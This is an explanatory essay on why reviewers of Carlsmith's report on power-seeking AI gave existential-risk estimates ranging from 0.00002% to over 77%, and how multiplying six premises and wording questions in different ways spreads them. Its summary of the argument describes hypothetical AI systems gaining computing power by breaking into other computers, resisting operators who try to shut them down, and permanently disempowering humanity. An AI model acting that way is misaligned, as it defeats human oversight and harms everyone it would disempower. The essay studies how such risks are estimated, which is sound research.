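# Does reviewers' disagreement over the power-seeking AI risk report make its estimates unreliable?

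## The report, its reviewers and the numbers they gave

In 2021 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on the risks of advanced AI, asked reviewers to assess *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report by one of its own researchers, Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith (2021) estimated a chance of about 5% that by 2070 AI systems will take power from humans and thereby cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The reviewers gave their own probabilities for the same outcome. David Thorstad, a philosopher, gave 0.00002%, or one in five million. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, gave more than 77%.

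After reading the same report, one reviewer thought the event nearly four million times as probable as another did. A funder deciding how much to spend on preventing such a catastrophe might ignore the estimates as unreliable. Whether that would be justified depends on how the reviewers arrived at their numbers and what, if anything, could be used to check them.

### What Carlsmith argues

Whatever an agent's goal is, it can usually achieve more of it with more money, more computing power and less interference, and it can't pursue the goal if someone switches it off. An AI system that makes plans, and whose model of the world includes these facts, therefore has a reason to gain and keep power even if nobody gave it power as a goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

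Carlsmith distinguishes power-seeking from ordinary malfunction. Suppose an AI system runs the electrical grid for two towns, and a flaw in its objectives leads it to send electricity to only one of them in certain storms. That may do serious harm, but operators can step in and fix it. But if the system breaks into other computers to get more processing power for its task, or resists when operators try to take it off the grid, then, unlike a leaking nuclear plant, it is working to prevent the repair.

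Carlsmith confines the argument to APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. An AI system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. It engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans, but it models only the board, so it has no strategic awareness. A thermostat does not plan. The definition is less demanding than "superintelligence", and Carlsmith accepts that it may include some systems too weak to pose much of a threat.

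The argument has six premises. The table gives Carlsmith's credence in each, meaning the probability he assigns to it. Each credence after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true, which is why he can multiply them.

| Premise | Claim | Carlsmith's credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
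| Incentives | People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It will be much harder to build APS systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do and still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total. | 65% | 14% |
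| Disempowerment | This power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith bases his 65% for timelines on other investigations at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. He spends little time on it and invites readers to substitute their own figure. He is much more uncertain about alignment difficulty and disempowerment. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would not seek power on any possible input. But a system only has to behave well on the inputs it actually receives, and developers may be able to limit its abilities and circumstances, so he goes no higher than 40%. On disempowerment, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of humans losing control everywhere. But he thinks a world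 that had already let such damage happen would be in dire trouble, and he again settles on 40%.

He says the resulting 5% varies between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations are salient to him. Using low guesses for the premises gave him about 1%, and using high guesses gave him about 40%. He also treats the product as a lower bound, since a catastrophe of this kind could happen even if one of the premises were false (for instance, if someone deployed a dangerous system by accident), and he would add a percentage point or two to cover that. He warns that the people he talks to most about these issues are heavily selected for being worried about them. He gives numbers anyway because he thinks they communicate more than a phrase like "significant risk" and make it easier for readers to find where they disagree.

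In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to above 10%. He gave only the new total and left the credences in the table as they were in 2021, so a reader cannot tell which of them had changed. He also does not discuss how to lower the risk, or how such work compares with work on other problems, and a funder would need to know both.

### The reviews

The report was part of Open Philanthropy's "Worldview Investigations" project, though its conclusions were Carlsmith's own. Open Philanthropy sent reviewers a form for comments and rough probabilities. Where reviewers allowed it, Carlsmith (2021) published their answers, with some replies of his own, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* on 16 December 2021.

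Ten of the twelve public reviews date from that original post. Carlsmith added Eli Lifland's in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023. In October 2023 he added forecasts from 21 superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts, who are not counted among the twelve reviewers. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in this form.

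Some of the figures are older than the post. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, dated his answers 10 August 2021 and described them as his views from about July. So for most reviewers, the right comparison is Carlsmith's original 5%, not the revised 2022 figure.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who described himself as less steeped in the AI debate, put the risk at 0.5%, mainly because he thought society would find it easier to correct misbehaving AI than Carlsmith supposes. He argued that competitors and institutions already hold in check powerful agents whose aims conflict with everyone else's, such as China and Amazon. An APS system would likewise arrive in a world full of other capable AI systems, many of which people could turn against it. Carlsmith replied that AI systems might check one another without leaving humans any power. Humans compete with each other all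 the time, and no single human rules the world, but chimpanzees are no better off for it. Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith therefore disagree about whether people with the tools they can control would keep up with AI systems they can't control.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares praised the report as clear and well-reasoned and agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but thought that figure much too low. He used a shorter version of the argument with three premises, multiplied his probabilities to get 77%, and thought even that a bit low, so the public summary lists him as above 77%. Much of his pessimism comes from two beliefs. He thinks a capable enough system could overpower everyone at once, for instance by designing microscopic machines that spread unnoticed and then kill, and he thinks this sort of ability arrives in jumps, because being 90% of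 the way to a working design does not give 90% of the effect. Carlsmith was unsure. He answered that early aeroplanes flew badly and then improved gradually, though he found it plausible that AI could cross some gaps in ability quickly.

In his review, Thorstad asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence and doubted that humans would lose power permanently. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he examines the leading defences of the idea and argues that none establishes it in a form strong enough to support the argument from power-seeking. If he is right, that is a good reason to lower one's estimate of the risk. It is less clear how it justifies an estimate as low as one in five million, because instrumental convergence may be true even if nobody has established it.

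In his answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Ben Garfinkel found the report much clearer than almost all other writing on the subject. Like Thorstad, he named instrumental convergence as the part that convinced him least. His overall estimate was 0.4%, which is low but still 20,000 times Thorstad's. Both men had other objections, and Thorstad's may have been stronger, so one should not expect their estimates to match. Even so, the estimates were this far apart although the stated reasons overlapped.

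### The twelve estimates

The table lists every public estimate from lowest to highest, with one of each reviewer's main reasons or points.

| Reviewer | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | Main ground or concern |
|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | Wants a positive case for instrumental convergence; doubts that disempowerment would be permanent |
| Anonymous 2, an academic computer scientist | under 0.001% | Hesitates over the definition of APS systems; human misuse of AI might supply early warnings |
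| Garfinkel | 0.4% | Expects APS systems later; selecting for systems that do not seek power may prove easy |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | Expects APS systems later; thinks correction relatively easy |
| Wallace | 2% | Expects APS systems later; suspects that building them at all requires understanding their goals |
| Anonymous 1, a software engineer on an AI research team | 2% | Expects early failures to prompt fixes before large ones happen |
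| Tarsney | 3.5% | Somewhat more hopeful about avoiding high-impact failures |
| Nanda | 9% | Wants more on the biases of those who decide whether to deploy |
| Levinstein | 12% | Wants more on the balance between aligned and misaligned AI, and on humans handing over power willingly |
| Lifland | 30% | Thinks the focus on avoiding catastrophe underweights the problem of many actors |
| Kokotajlo | 65% | Expects APS systems soon, with 2030 as his median; doubts that society will respond well |
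| Soares | above 77% | Expects APS systems soon and an incompetent response |

The highest estimate, 77%, is about 3.9 million times the lowest, 0.00002%. Most of that factor comes from the bottom of the table. The estimates rise 20,000-fold from Thorstad to Garfinkel, then a little under 200-fold from Garfinkel to Soares. In percentage points, the large gaps are instead at the top. The seven lowest estimates are all within 3.5 points of one another, while those of Lifland, Kokotajlo and Soares are far higher, and Lifland's is also far from the other two.

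Two reviewers gave estimates below 0.1% and two gave estimates above 50%. The other eight range from 0.4% to 30%, a 75-fold difference. Carlsmith's 5% falls within that range, with seven of the twelve reviewers lower and five higher. His own low and high guesses gave a range of about 1% to about 40%, which includes exactly half of the reviewers' estimates, so he had anticipated a good part of the disagreement but far from all of it. "Anonymous 2" and Soares gave bounds instead of exact values, so the full spread is a little uncertain at both ends.

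One could read these figures as useless to a funder. Capable people studied the same argument and gave estimates ranging from practically zero to more than three in four. A grant-maker who consulted only Thorstad would have dropped the subject, while one who consulted only Soares would have treated it as an emergency. Either grant-maker would have learned a good deal about the reviewer's views but perhaps very little about AI.

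The reviewers may instead have been reporting real uncertainty about a hard question. In 2021 they had no APS system to examine, the period stretched almost fifty years ahead, and the answer depended on how governments, companies and machines would behave in circumstances nobody had seen. If so, we should expect people who weigh the arguments differently to give different numbers, and a funder can learn from their disagreement that the risk could be tiny or very large.

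The reviews contain some evidence for each view. Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith disagreed about how the world works, and further research could in principle shift either of them. But two other differences look much more like noise. Garfinkel and Thorstad shared an objection, yet their estimates differed by a factor of 20,000, and Carlsmith found that his own central estimate varied by a factor of ten with his mood.

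## How multiplying six judgements widens the disagreement

Open Philanthropy's form asked for a rough probability on each of the six premises, and most reviewers' overall figures are the product of those six. Carlsmith published the premise-level answers with the reviews. The table lists them in order of the reviewers' stated totals, with Carlsmith's own answers for comparison. The "product" column shows the product of the six probabilities in each row.

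| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.000022% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | no answer | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | – | under 0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.41% | 0.4% |
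| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.52% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 1.7% (five premises) | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
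| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | not separate | 95% | 95% for the last three together | – | – | 77% (three premises) | above 77% |

Nine reviewers answered all six questions, and for all but Kokotajlo, the stated total matches the product of their answers, allowing for rounding. Soares's three-premise version has no separate premise about incentives and treats everything after alignment difficulty as one step. Wallace gave no figure for catastrophe. Anonymous 2 skipped alignment difficulty and mostly gave bounds for the other questions. That reviewer's answer on timelines may mean "above 0.99%" instead of "above 99%", and the reviewer may have misread the premise about catastrophe.

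### How modest gaps build up

Garfinkel's overall estimate is 0.4% and Lifland's is 30%, but their answers to the separate premises are much closer. Lifland's are higher by a factor of 2.2 on timelines, 1.1 on incentives, 5 on alignment difficulty, 1.8 on high-impact failures, 2.7 on disempowerment and 1.3 on catastrophe. Most of these are ordinary disagreements. One person can give a technology a 30% chance of arriving within fifty years and another can give it 65% without either thinking the other unreasonable. But the six factors multiply to about 74.

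The typical factor here is only about two, but six factors of two multiply to 64. A reviewer who answers 60% to every premise gets a total of 4.7%, while one who answers 80% gets 26% and one who answers 90% gets 53%. So a person can move from roughly Carlsmith's total to roughly Lifland's by becoming somewhat more confident at each step.

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so on a logarithmic scale the gap between two reviewers' totals is the sum of their gaps on the six premises. Gaps add up when they run in the same direction and cancel when they run in opposite directions. Tarsney and Anonymous 1 disagree on all six premises, by as much as a factor of four on high-impact failures, yet their totals are 3.5% and 2.3%. Anonymous 1 assigns higher probabilities to three of the premises and lower probabilities to the other three, so the gaps mostly cancel.

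But such cancellation is fairly rare in these reviews. Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner are at or below Carlsmith on every premise, and Lifland and Kokotajlo are at or above him on every premise. Excluding Thorstad, the variance of the other eight complete totals on the log scale is about twice what it would be if a reviewer's answer to one premise were unrelated to their answers to the others.

One belief could reasonably lower Garfinkel's answers on alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment together. He thinks large collections of separate AI systems, rather than single unified ones, will probably do the most important work, much as thousands of people and many pieces of software develop a space station. Serious misalignment might then come from how the parts interact. He is more optimistic about that kind of world, partly because keeping humans involved seems a much more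 promising safeguard there.

Beliefs about how society reacts to accidents also affect more than one of the six judgements. Kokotajlo thinks much of the optimism about AI depends on warning shots, meaning early failures bad enough to make people act but not too bad to recover from, and he sees many ways we might not get them. Soares doubts that warning shots would help even if they came. He cites the coronavirus as a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics that he expects the world to waste. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but he pointed to the reaction to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which did far less damage. Someone who agrees with Soares on this will tend to assign high probabilities to both high-impact failures and disempowerment.

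Carlsmith explained his gap with Soares this way. He guessed that he puts more weight on hopeful possibilities across many questions, including how easy alignment is, how suddenly AI improves and how competently people respond. He therefore gives a significant chance of "no" to many premises that Soares puts above 90%, "and this adds up". A commenter on Carlsmith's forum post, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, raised a similar worry that some people are more optimistic in general, which makes it hard to compare one person's absolute estimate with another's. This is less of a problem when comparing one person's estimates of different risks.

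### Which premises matter most

The nine complete rows also allow a rough calculation of how much each premise contributes to the spread. The variance of the log totals measures how far the reviewers lie from their average. One can define a premise's share of that variance as the covariance of its log answers with the log totals, divided by the variance of the log totals. The six shares add up to 100%. A premise gets a large share if reviewers disagree widely about it and those who give it low answers also end up with low totals.

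| Premise | Share of the spread, nine reviewers | Share without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 1% | 20% |
| Incentives | 9% | 2% |
| Alignment difficulty | 48% | 25% |
| High-impact failures | 6% | 17% |
| Disempowerment | 36% | 25% |
| Catastrophe | under 1% | 11% |

Thorstad's distance from the average accounts for about 77% of the variance, so the first column mostly reflects his answers. Without him, alignment difficulty and disempowerment still matter most, but timelines matter nearly as much. Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel, who have the two lowest totals among the remaining eight, are also the two who most doubt that APS systems will exist by 2070. Part of their optimism is therefore about when such systems will arrive, and a later cut-off date might have brought them somewhat closer to the others.

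Anonymous 1 gave the premise about high-impact failures 10%, while Lifland and Kokotajlo each gave it 90%, the widest disagreement over any premise among the eight reviewers. But Anonymous 1 also gave 80% to alignment difficulty and 90% to disempowerment, so that reviewer's overall estimate ended up near the middle. If Anonymous 1 had been optimistic about the other premises too, high-impact failures would account for a larger share of the disagreement in the overall estimates.

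With so few reviewers, one changed answer could reorder the second column. The shares are still enough to show that the disagreement among everyone except Thorstad comes from more than one question. Settling how difficult alignment is would remove perhaps a quarter of the spread among these eight people.

### Thorstad's two low answers

Thorstad's product is about 233,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's, and the explanation that fits Garfinkel and Lifland doesn't apply here. Most of the gap comes from two premises. Thorstad gives alignment difficulty 0.1% where Carlsmith gives it 40%, a factor of 400, and he gives disempowerment 0.5% where Carlsmith gives it 40%, a factor of 80. Together they make a factor of 32,000, or about 84% of the gap on a log scale. The other four premises contribute a factor of only about seven, mostly because Thorstad gives incentives 20% and Carlsmith gives them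 80%. On timelines and catastrophe, Thorstad is slightly more pessimistic than Carlsmith.

Thorstad's doubts about instrumental convergence bear on alignment difficulty. If most goals give a system no strong reason to gain power over people, it may not be very difficult to build one that leaves people in charge. He also wanted a clearer account of agentic planning and of how much strategic awareness the argument requires. His doubt that people would lose power permanently bears on the disempowerment premise, which is false if humans lose control but later recover it.

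These doubts are reasons to go below 40%, but they do not by themselves lead to 0.1% and 0.5%. Garfinkel shares the doubt about instrumental convergence and still gives alignment difficulty 15%, which is 150 times Thorstad's answer. If Thorstad had used Garfinkel's answers for these two premises and kept his own for the other four, his total would have been 0.2%, half of Garfinkel's. So the 20,000-fold difference between their totals comes mainly from how much each man changed these two estimates in response to similar doubts.

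A very low probability can be reasonable, but it needs a correspondingly strong reason. One commenter on Carlsmith's post of the reviews pointed out that anyone who divides belief among millions of possibilities has to give most of them tiny probabilities, though the same commenter found some of the reviewers' figures ridiculous. Answering 0.1% means being willing to bet at 999 to 1 against the premise, in a field where, as Garfinkel complained, some of the central concepts are still fuzzy.

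Multiplication also makes a very low answer affect the total much more than a very high one. If Soares raised one of his answers from 95% to 99.9%, his total would go up by about a twentieth. If Thorstad raised his answer on alignment difficulty from 0.1% to 5%, his total would become fifty times as large. An extreme optimist can bring the total close to zero by giving a very low answer on any one of several premises. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, notes that one might challenge the argument on technological, financial or political grounds before the question of power-seeking comes up. An extreme pessimist has to be confident about every premise to reach a high total, which still can't go above 100%. This largely explains why the ratios between estimates are much larger at the bottom of the range than at the top.

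### The multi-stage objection

Soares and Kokotajlo argue that splitting the question into six steps makes the answer too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares calls this the multi-stage fallacy. People like to seem reasonably uncertain, so they tend to give each step a probability of around 50%. Three such steps multiply to about 12.5%, and six to about 1.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between those figures, and Soares worries that it is largely a result of the number of steps.

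Multiplication is valid if each answer assumes that the earlier premises are true, but Soares argues that people don't adjust enough for those premises. Suppose someone thinks two pictures of the world are equally likely. In one, society handles AI badly, and there is a 90% chance of high-impact failures followed by a 90% chance of disempowerment. In the other, society handles it well, and the chances are 30% and 10%. Before anything has happened, this person would put high-impact failures at 60% and disempowerment at 50%, the averages of the two pictures. Multiplying those gives 30%. But high-impact failures would be evidence for the bad picture, making it 75% likely and raising the chance of disempowerment to 70%, so the right answer is 60% times 70%, or 42%.

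A commenter on Carlsmith's post gave a simpler illustration. One can always add more conditions to an argument, such as that the universe has not been destroyed in the meantime. If people, out of modesty, give each condition no more than 99%, ten of them lower the overall probability by about a tenth, even though they add nothing of interest.

How large is the effect in practice? Three reviewers provide some evidence:

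- Soares tried the experiment on himself. His three answers gave 77%. When he quickly answered all six premises, he chose 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which gave 69%. He thinks both figures are too low.
- Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44%, but he states 65%. Kokotajlo explained in the comments that his real view is more pessimistic than the product, for reasons connected with this fallacy.
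- Garfinkel was surprised that his answers implied only 0.4%, and said that he would have predicted something closer to a couple of per cent. He was open to the idea that the number of steps had biased him downward, even if the argument really does depend on many things going wrong.

Going by these figures, the six-step version lowered the estimate by a factor of about 1.1 for Soares, 1.5 for Kokotajlo and perhaps 5 for Garfinkel. This pattern makes sense, because an answer of 95% leaves much less room for error than an answer of 30%. But it doesn't show that the higher figure is right in each case. Garfinkel may have been surprised because the steps misled him, or because they corrected an earlier impression that was too high.

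Carlsmith took the second possibility seriously. In his replies to Soares, he argued that some claims really do require several separate things to happen, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. He thought such a prediction should be broken into steps, because a vivid story can hide how much has to happen for it to come true. In his view, the skill lies in finding the steps an argument actually has. If an underlying factor, such as how competent society is, drives several of them, he recommended making that factor a premise and asking how likely it is.

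He also thought three steps were close to the minimum: advanced AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. A reasonable person can be unsure about each for different reasons. He did not see why the difficulty of alignment should be closely connected with when APS systems arrive. The most plausible connection he could find was in people's beliefs, because if the most pessimistic school of thought is right about one premise, it is more likely to be right about the others.

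Carlsmith still conceded some ground. He told Soares that he was considering a higher figure for disempowerment, because a world that has already suffered a trillion dollars of damage from AI is more likely to lose control altogether. He agreed with Garfinkel that the argument's structure might have introduced some downward bias. His answers for the middle of the argument (alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment) multiply to about 10%. In a comment under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he said that 10% for the combined claim did not seem obviously overconfident to him. This is only somewhat reassuring, because he already knew the product when he said it.

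### Asking how things go well

Soares also objected to the choice of which outcome gets the long list of conditions. Carlsmith's appendix restates the argument in positive terms, but there survival requires only that at least one of several things goes right, so the restatement turns a 5% risk into a 95% chance of survival. Soares proposed a list in which survival needs everything to go right: at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously and is competent at it. Someone who gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would conclude that humanity had only a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares did not offer these numbers as his own, but used them to show that the same caution in assigning probabilities can produce a low risk or a high one.

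Carlsmith found the example helpful but answered that its conclusion depends on whether survival needs all three conditions. It surely doesn't, since people might survive with less than twenty years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. The 22.5% leaves out those cases. The dispute is then again about the world, specifically how many separate things have to go right for people to survive and how many have to go wrong for them not to.

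Lifland thinks the report leans toward low estimates because its premises cover how a catastrophe would happen and not what would secure success. He compares securing success to playing a strategy board game, where players look for positions from which they can expect to win. For AI, such a position would be one in which nobody is likely to deploy a system that takes power. The report's premises instead encourage readers to picture a particular system and estimate how likely it is to cause a disaster, which makes it easy to forget how many developers there may be. If twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying a disastrous system, the chance that at least one would do so would be 64%.

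Carlsmith accepted that the report could say more about the need for a situation in which no one deploys such systems. But he thought Lifland's wider question, about reaching a really good future, would bring in far too much, including human misuse of well-behaved AI and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland replied that even someone concerned only with obvious catastrophes needs to know which situations are stable enough to prevent them. He still multiplied the six premises like everyone else, and got 30% because he gave four of them higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. He put the risk of any existential catastrophe brought about by AI, including routes the premises leave out, at about 35–40%.

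If the multi-stage objection is right, multiplying the premises affects the spread of the estimates as well as their level. Multiplication makes Kokotajlo's estimate about 107 times Garfinkel's. The ratio is only about 30 if we compare the 65% that Kokotajlo believes with the roughly 2% that Garfinkel would have guessed. It is about 160 in the published totals, because Kokotajlo adjusted his figure upward and Garfinkel did not.

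The objection could apply even more strongly to Thorstad. His 0.5% for disempowerment is conditional on alignment having turned out to be very difficult, which he gave a 0.1% chance, and on AI having already done enormous damage. Someone who had been that wrong about AI would have good reason to trust their optimism less, unless their doubts about permanent disempowerment were separate. If Thorstad had given disempowerment the same 30% as Garfinkel, his total would have been 0.0013%, which is sixty times his actual total but still about 300 times lower than Garfinkel's. His 0.1% for alignment difficulty accounts for a factor of 150 in that remaining gap, and the other four premises together account for a factor of about two.

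## How much of the spread comes from the questions and the choice of reviewers

Some of the spread in the reviewers' estimates may come from how they read the questions and how they were chosen, and have little to do with AI. Two people who agree about what is likely to happen can give different probabilities if they read a question differently, and a funder who invites a few people with unusual views will get a wider range of estimates.

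### What the reviewers thought they were estimating

In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy asked for rough probabilities of "imprecisely operationalized claims" and wanted only "a loose sense" of where each reviewer stood. It preferred even rough numbers to words such as "plausible" or "unlikely". A footnote explained probabilities in terms of bets. Someone who thinks an event is less than 10% likely would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die comes up 1 than if the event happens. So reviewers had a fairly clear idea of what a probability meant, but a less clear idea of which events they were assigning probabilities to.

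Garfinkel had the most trouble with permanent disempowerment, which he called the central thing the report tries to predict. He could think of clear cases, such as AI systems killing everyone or an AI government imprisoning people. But he didn't know whether to count the world in Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, where computer emulations of human minds come to dominate the economy. Carlsmith replied that this depended on whether the emulations were human and on how far people had intended the change. He accepted that a takeover through a long series of voluntary trades, which most people would have rejected on reflection, was an edge case. Garfinkel also asked about an AI dictator that governs well but refuses to give up power. Carlsmith was inclined not to count it if people could still direct plenty of resources as they wished.

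Aschenbrenner read "disempowerment" more mildly than Carlsmith did. He thought people would fight hard against an AI system with terrible goals and would probably win, so the systems that did gain control would mostly have goals that were only slightly off. He compared the typical result to a disfavoured political party taking office, and said his objection was probably mostly to the framing of the word. Carlsmith had in mind people who badly wanted to stop what was happening but couldn't. This difference helps explain why Aschenbrenner gave the catastrophe premise 50% and Carlsmith gave it 95%. They also disagreed about substance, because Aschenbrenner thought AI systems might end up with better values than ours. If he had answered 95%, his total would have risen from 0.5% to about 1%.

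Garfinkel had a different problem with the premise about high-impact failures. He didn't know what to picture as a trillion dollars of damage from AI, since it could be a financial crash, a pandemic, a bad economic policy or the collapse of one very valuable company. Some of these would be far more alarming than others, and he would have preferred to skip the premise and estimate disempowerment directly. A reviewer who pictures mild failures will think them more likely than a reviewer who pictures severe ones, but will think them less likely to lead to disempowerment.

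This sort of ambiguity mostly disappears when the answers are multiplied. Anonymous 1 gave high-impact failures 10% and disempowerment 90%, while Garfinkel gave them 50% and 30%. They differ by a factor of five on the first premise and three on the second, but their combined figures are 9% and 15%. Part of the seemingly sharp disagreement about accidents may be about where to draw the line between the two steps.

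Confusion about planning might matter more. An APS system plans by definition, but Garfinkel and Carlsmith meant different things by "planning". Garfinkel counted a system as planning if it could improve its decisions by thinking for longer, without learning from new experience. AlphaGo does this when it searches through possible sequences of moves. Garfinkel doubted that its neural network would count without the search, because the network runs each position through a fixed series of layers and then gives its answer. Carlsmith counted a system as planning if something like a simulation of the consequences helps determine what it does, even if this happens inside such a network.

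They argued about this in the review and again in the comments on Carlsmith's post of the reviews, where Garfinkel wrote that they still hadn't understood each other. He suspected that such differences were an underappreciated source of disagreement about AI risk. He had some sympathy for the idea that planning makes AI much more dangerous, because a system could work out a harmful strategy internally without anyone seeing clumsy early attempts. So his answer on alignment difficulty, 15%, depends partly on how he understood planning. He was also unsure how serious a case of power-seeking had to be before it counted, and assumed some minimum. A reviewer who counted trivial cases would have given a higher estimate.

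A rough calculation shows how much such differences could contribute. If each reviewer's reading of a premise typically raises or lowers the answer by a factor of 1.5, and the effects on the six premises are independent, some will cancel and the total will typically be off by a factor of about 2.7 (on a log scale, the typical error grows with the square root of the number of premises). Errors of that size would account for about a third of the variance among the eight complete totals other than Thorstad's. If the typical factor were 1.25, they would account for about a tenth. These factors are guesses, but the errors would have to be quite large for wording to explain most of the disagreement among these eight people.

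Carlsmith's own credences may also have pulled the reviewers' answers together. Reviewers had read them in the report, and the form repeated all six just before asking for an overall probability. On incentives, Aschenbrenner wrote, "Joe gives 80%; that seems right to me." He matched Carlsmith on three of the six premises, and four of the eleven reviewers who gave a figure for incentives chose exactly 80%. They may have agreed with him, or they may have been influenced by anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number seen before giving one's own. If anchoring did affect the answers, the reviewers would have disagreed more without seeing his figures.

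### Leaving out the doubtful answers

Three of the twelve estimates are hard to compare with the rest. Anonymous 2 skipped one question and may have misread another, Wallace skipped one, and Soares used his own three premises. The table shows the range without these three estimates, and the range with only Thorstad's removed.

| Estimates included | Lowest | Highest | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
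| All twelve | 0.00002% | above 77% | about 3.9 million |
| Without Anonymous 2, Wallace and Soares | 0.00002% | 65% | about 3.3 million |
| Without Thorstad | under 0.001% | above 77% | over 77,000 |
| Without Thorstad and Anonymous 2 | 0.4% | above 77% | about 190 |
| Without Thorstad, Anonymous 2, Wallace and Soares | 0.4% | 65% | about 160 |

Removing the doubtful answers hardly changes the range, because the estimate that makes it so wide, Thorstad's, is one of the clearest on the list. He answered all six questions, his stated total matches the product of his answers, and his low figures fit the doubts he expressed. Even if his estimate seems strange, there is no good reason to set it aside as a clerical problem. But without his estimate and Anonymous 2's, the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest falls from millions to less than two hundred.

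The high end of the range doesn't depend on Soares's unusual way of dividing up the argument, because Kokotajlo used the standard premises and still arrived at 65%.

### Percentages, odds and very small numbers

A reviewer can understand a question and still have trouble turning a feeling into a number. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which specialists and superforecasters explained and debated their estimates of threats to humanity. The organisers also surveyed college graduates from the general public. The median respondent gave human extinction by 2100 a 5% chance when asked for a percentage. In a follow-up that asked for odds and supplied examples of very unlikely events, the median answer was about 1 in 30 million.

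The second answer is 1.5 million times smaller than the first, which is close to the ratio between Soares's and Thorstad's estimates. The difference between the two answers came from changing how the organisers asked the question.

Very small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is asked. Suppose someone thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely. Asked for a percentage, they may say 1%, because it looks very low and 0.0001% seems oddly precise for a guess. Asked for odds, they may say "one in a million" without much thought, because it's a common phrase. The two answers differ by a factor of 10,000, though the person's opinion hasn't changed. The wording matters far less in the middle of the scale, where wavering between 40% and 50% changes the estimate by only a quarter.

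A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* thought the same mechanism could make 0.1% feel low and the equal chance of one in a thousand feel high. Others suspected that the examples had affected people's estimates more than the odds format had. People who have just read about several very rare events may conclude that they are expected to give very small numbers. Because the follow-up introduced odds and examples together, it can't separate the two effects. One commenter proposed a better test, giving some people percentages with rare examples and others odds with common ones, such as the chance of a coin landing tails.

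We can't tell from the public survey how large the effect would be on the reviewers. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's experts, most of whom already had considered views, and on superforecasters, who use probabilities all the time. Most of Open Philanthropy's reviewers had probably thought more about AI risk than a typical survey respondent had. Another commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be very large. If the odds format lowered the public's answers a million-fold and experts' answers a thousand-fold, the effect on experts would still be greater than the whole gap between Garfinkel and Soares.

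Open Philanthropy asked its reviewers for rough probabilities and let them enter any figure. Most of the probabilities printed on the form were ordinary percentages, such as the 10% in the footnote about bets, Carlsmith's credences of 40% to 95% and his total of about 5%. The only very small figure was about 0.1%, given as Carlsmith's low-end estimate (elsewhere he gives about 1%). Of the 54 answers from the nine reviewers who answered every question, 52 lie between 10% and 98%. The other two are Thorstad's 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment.

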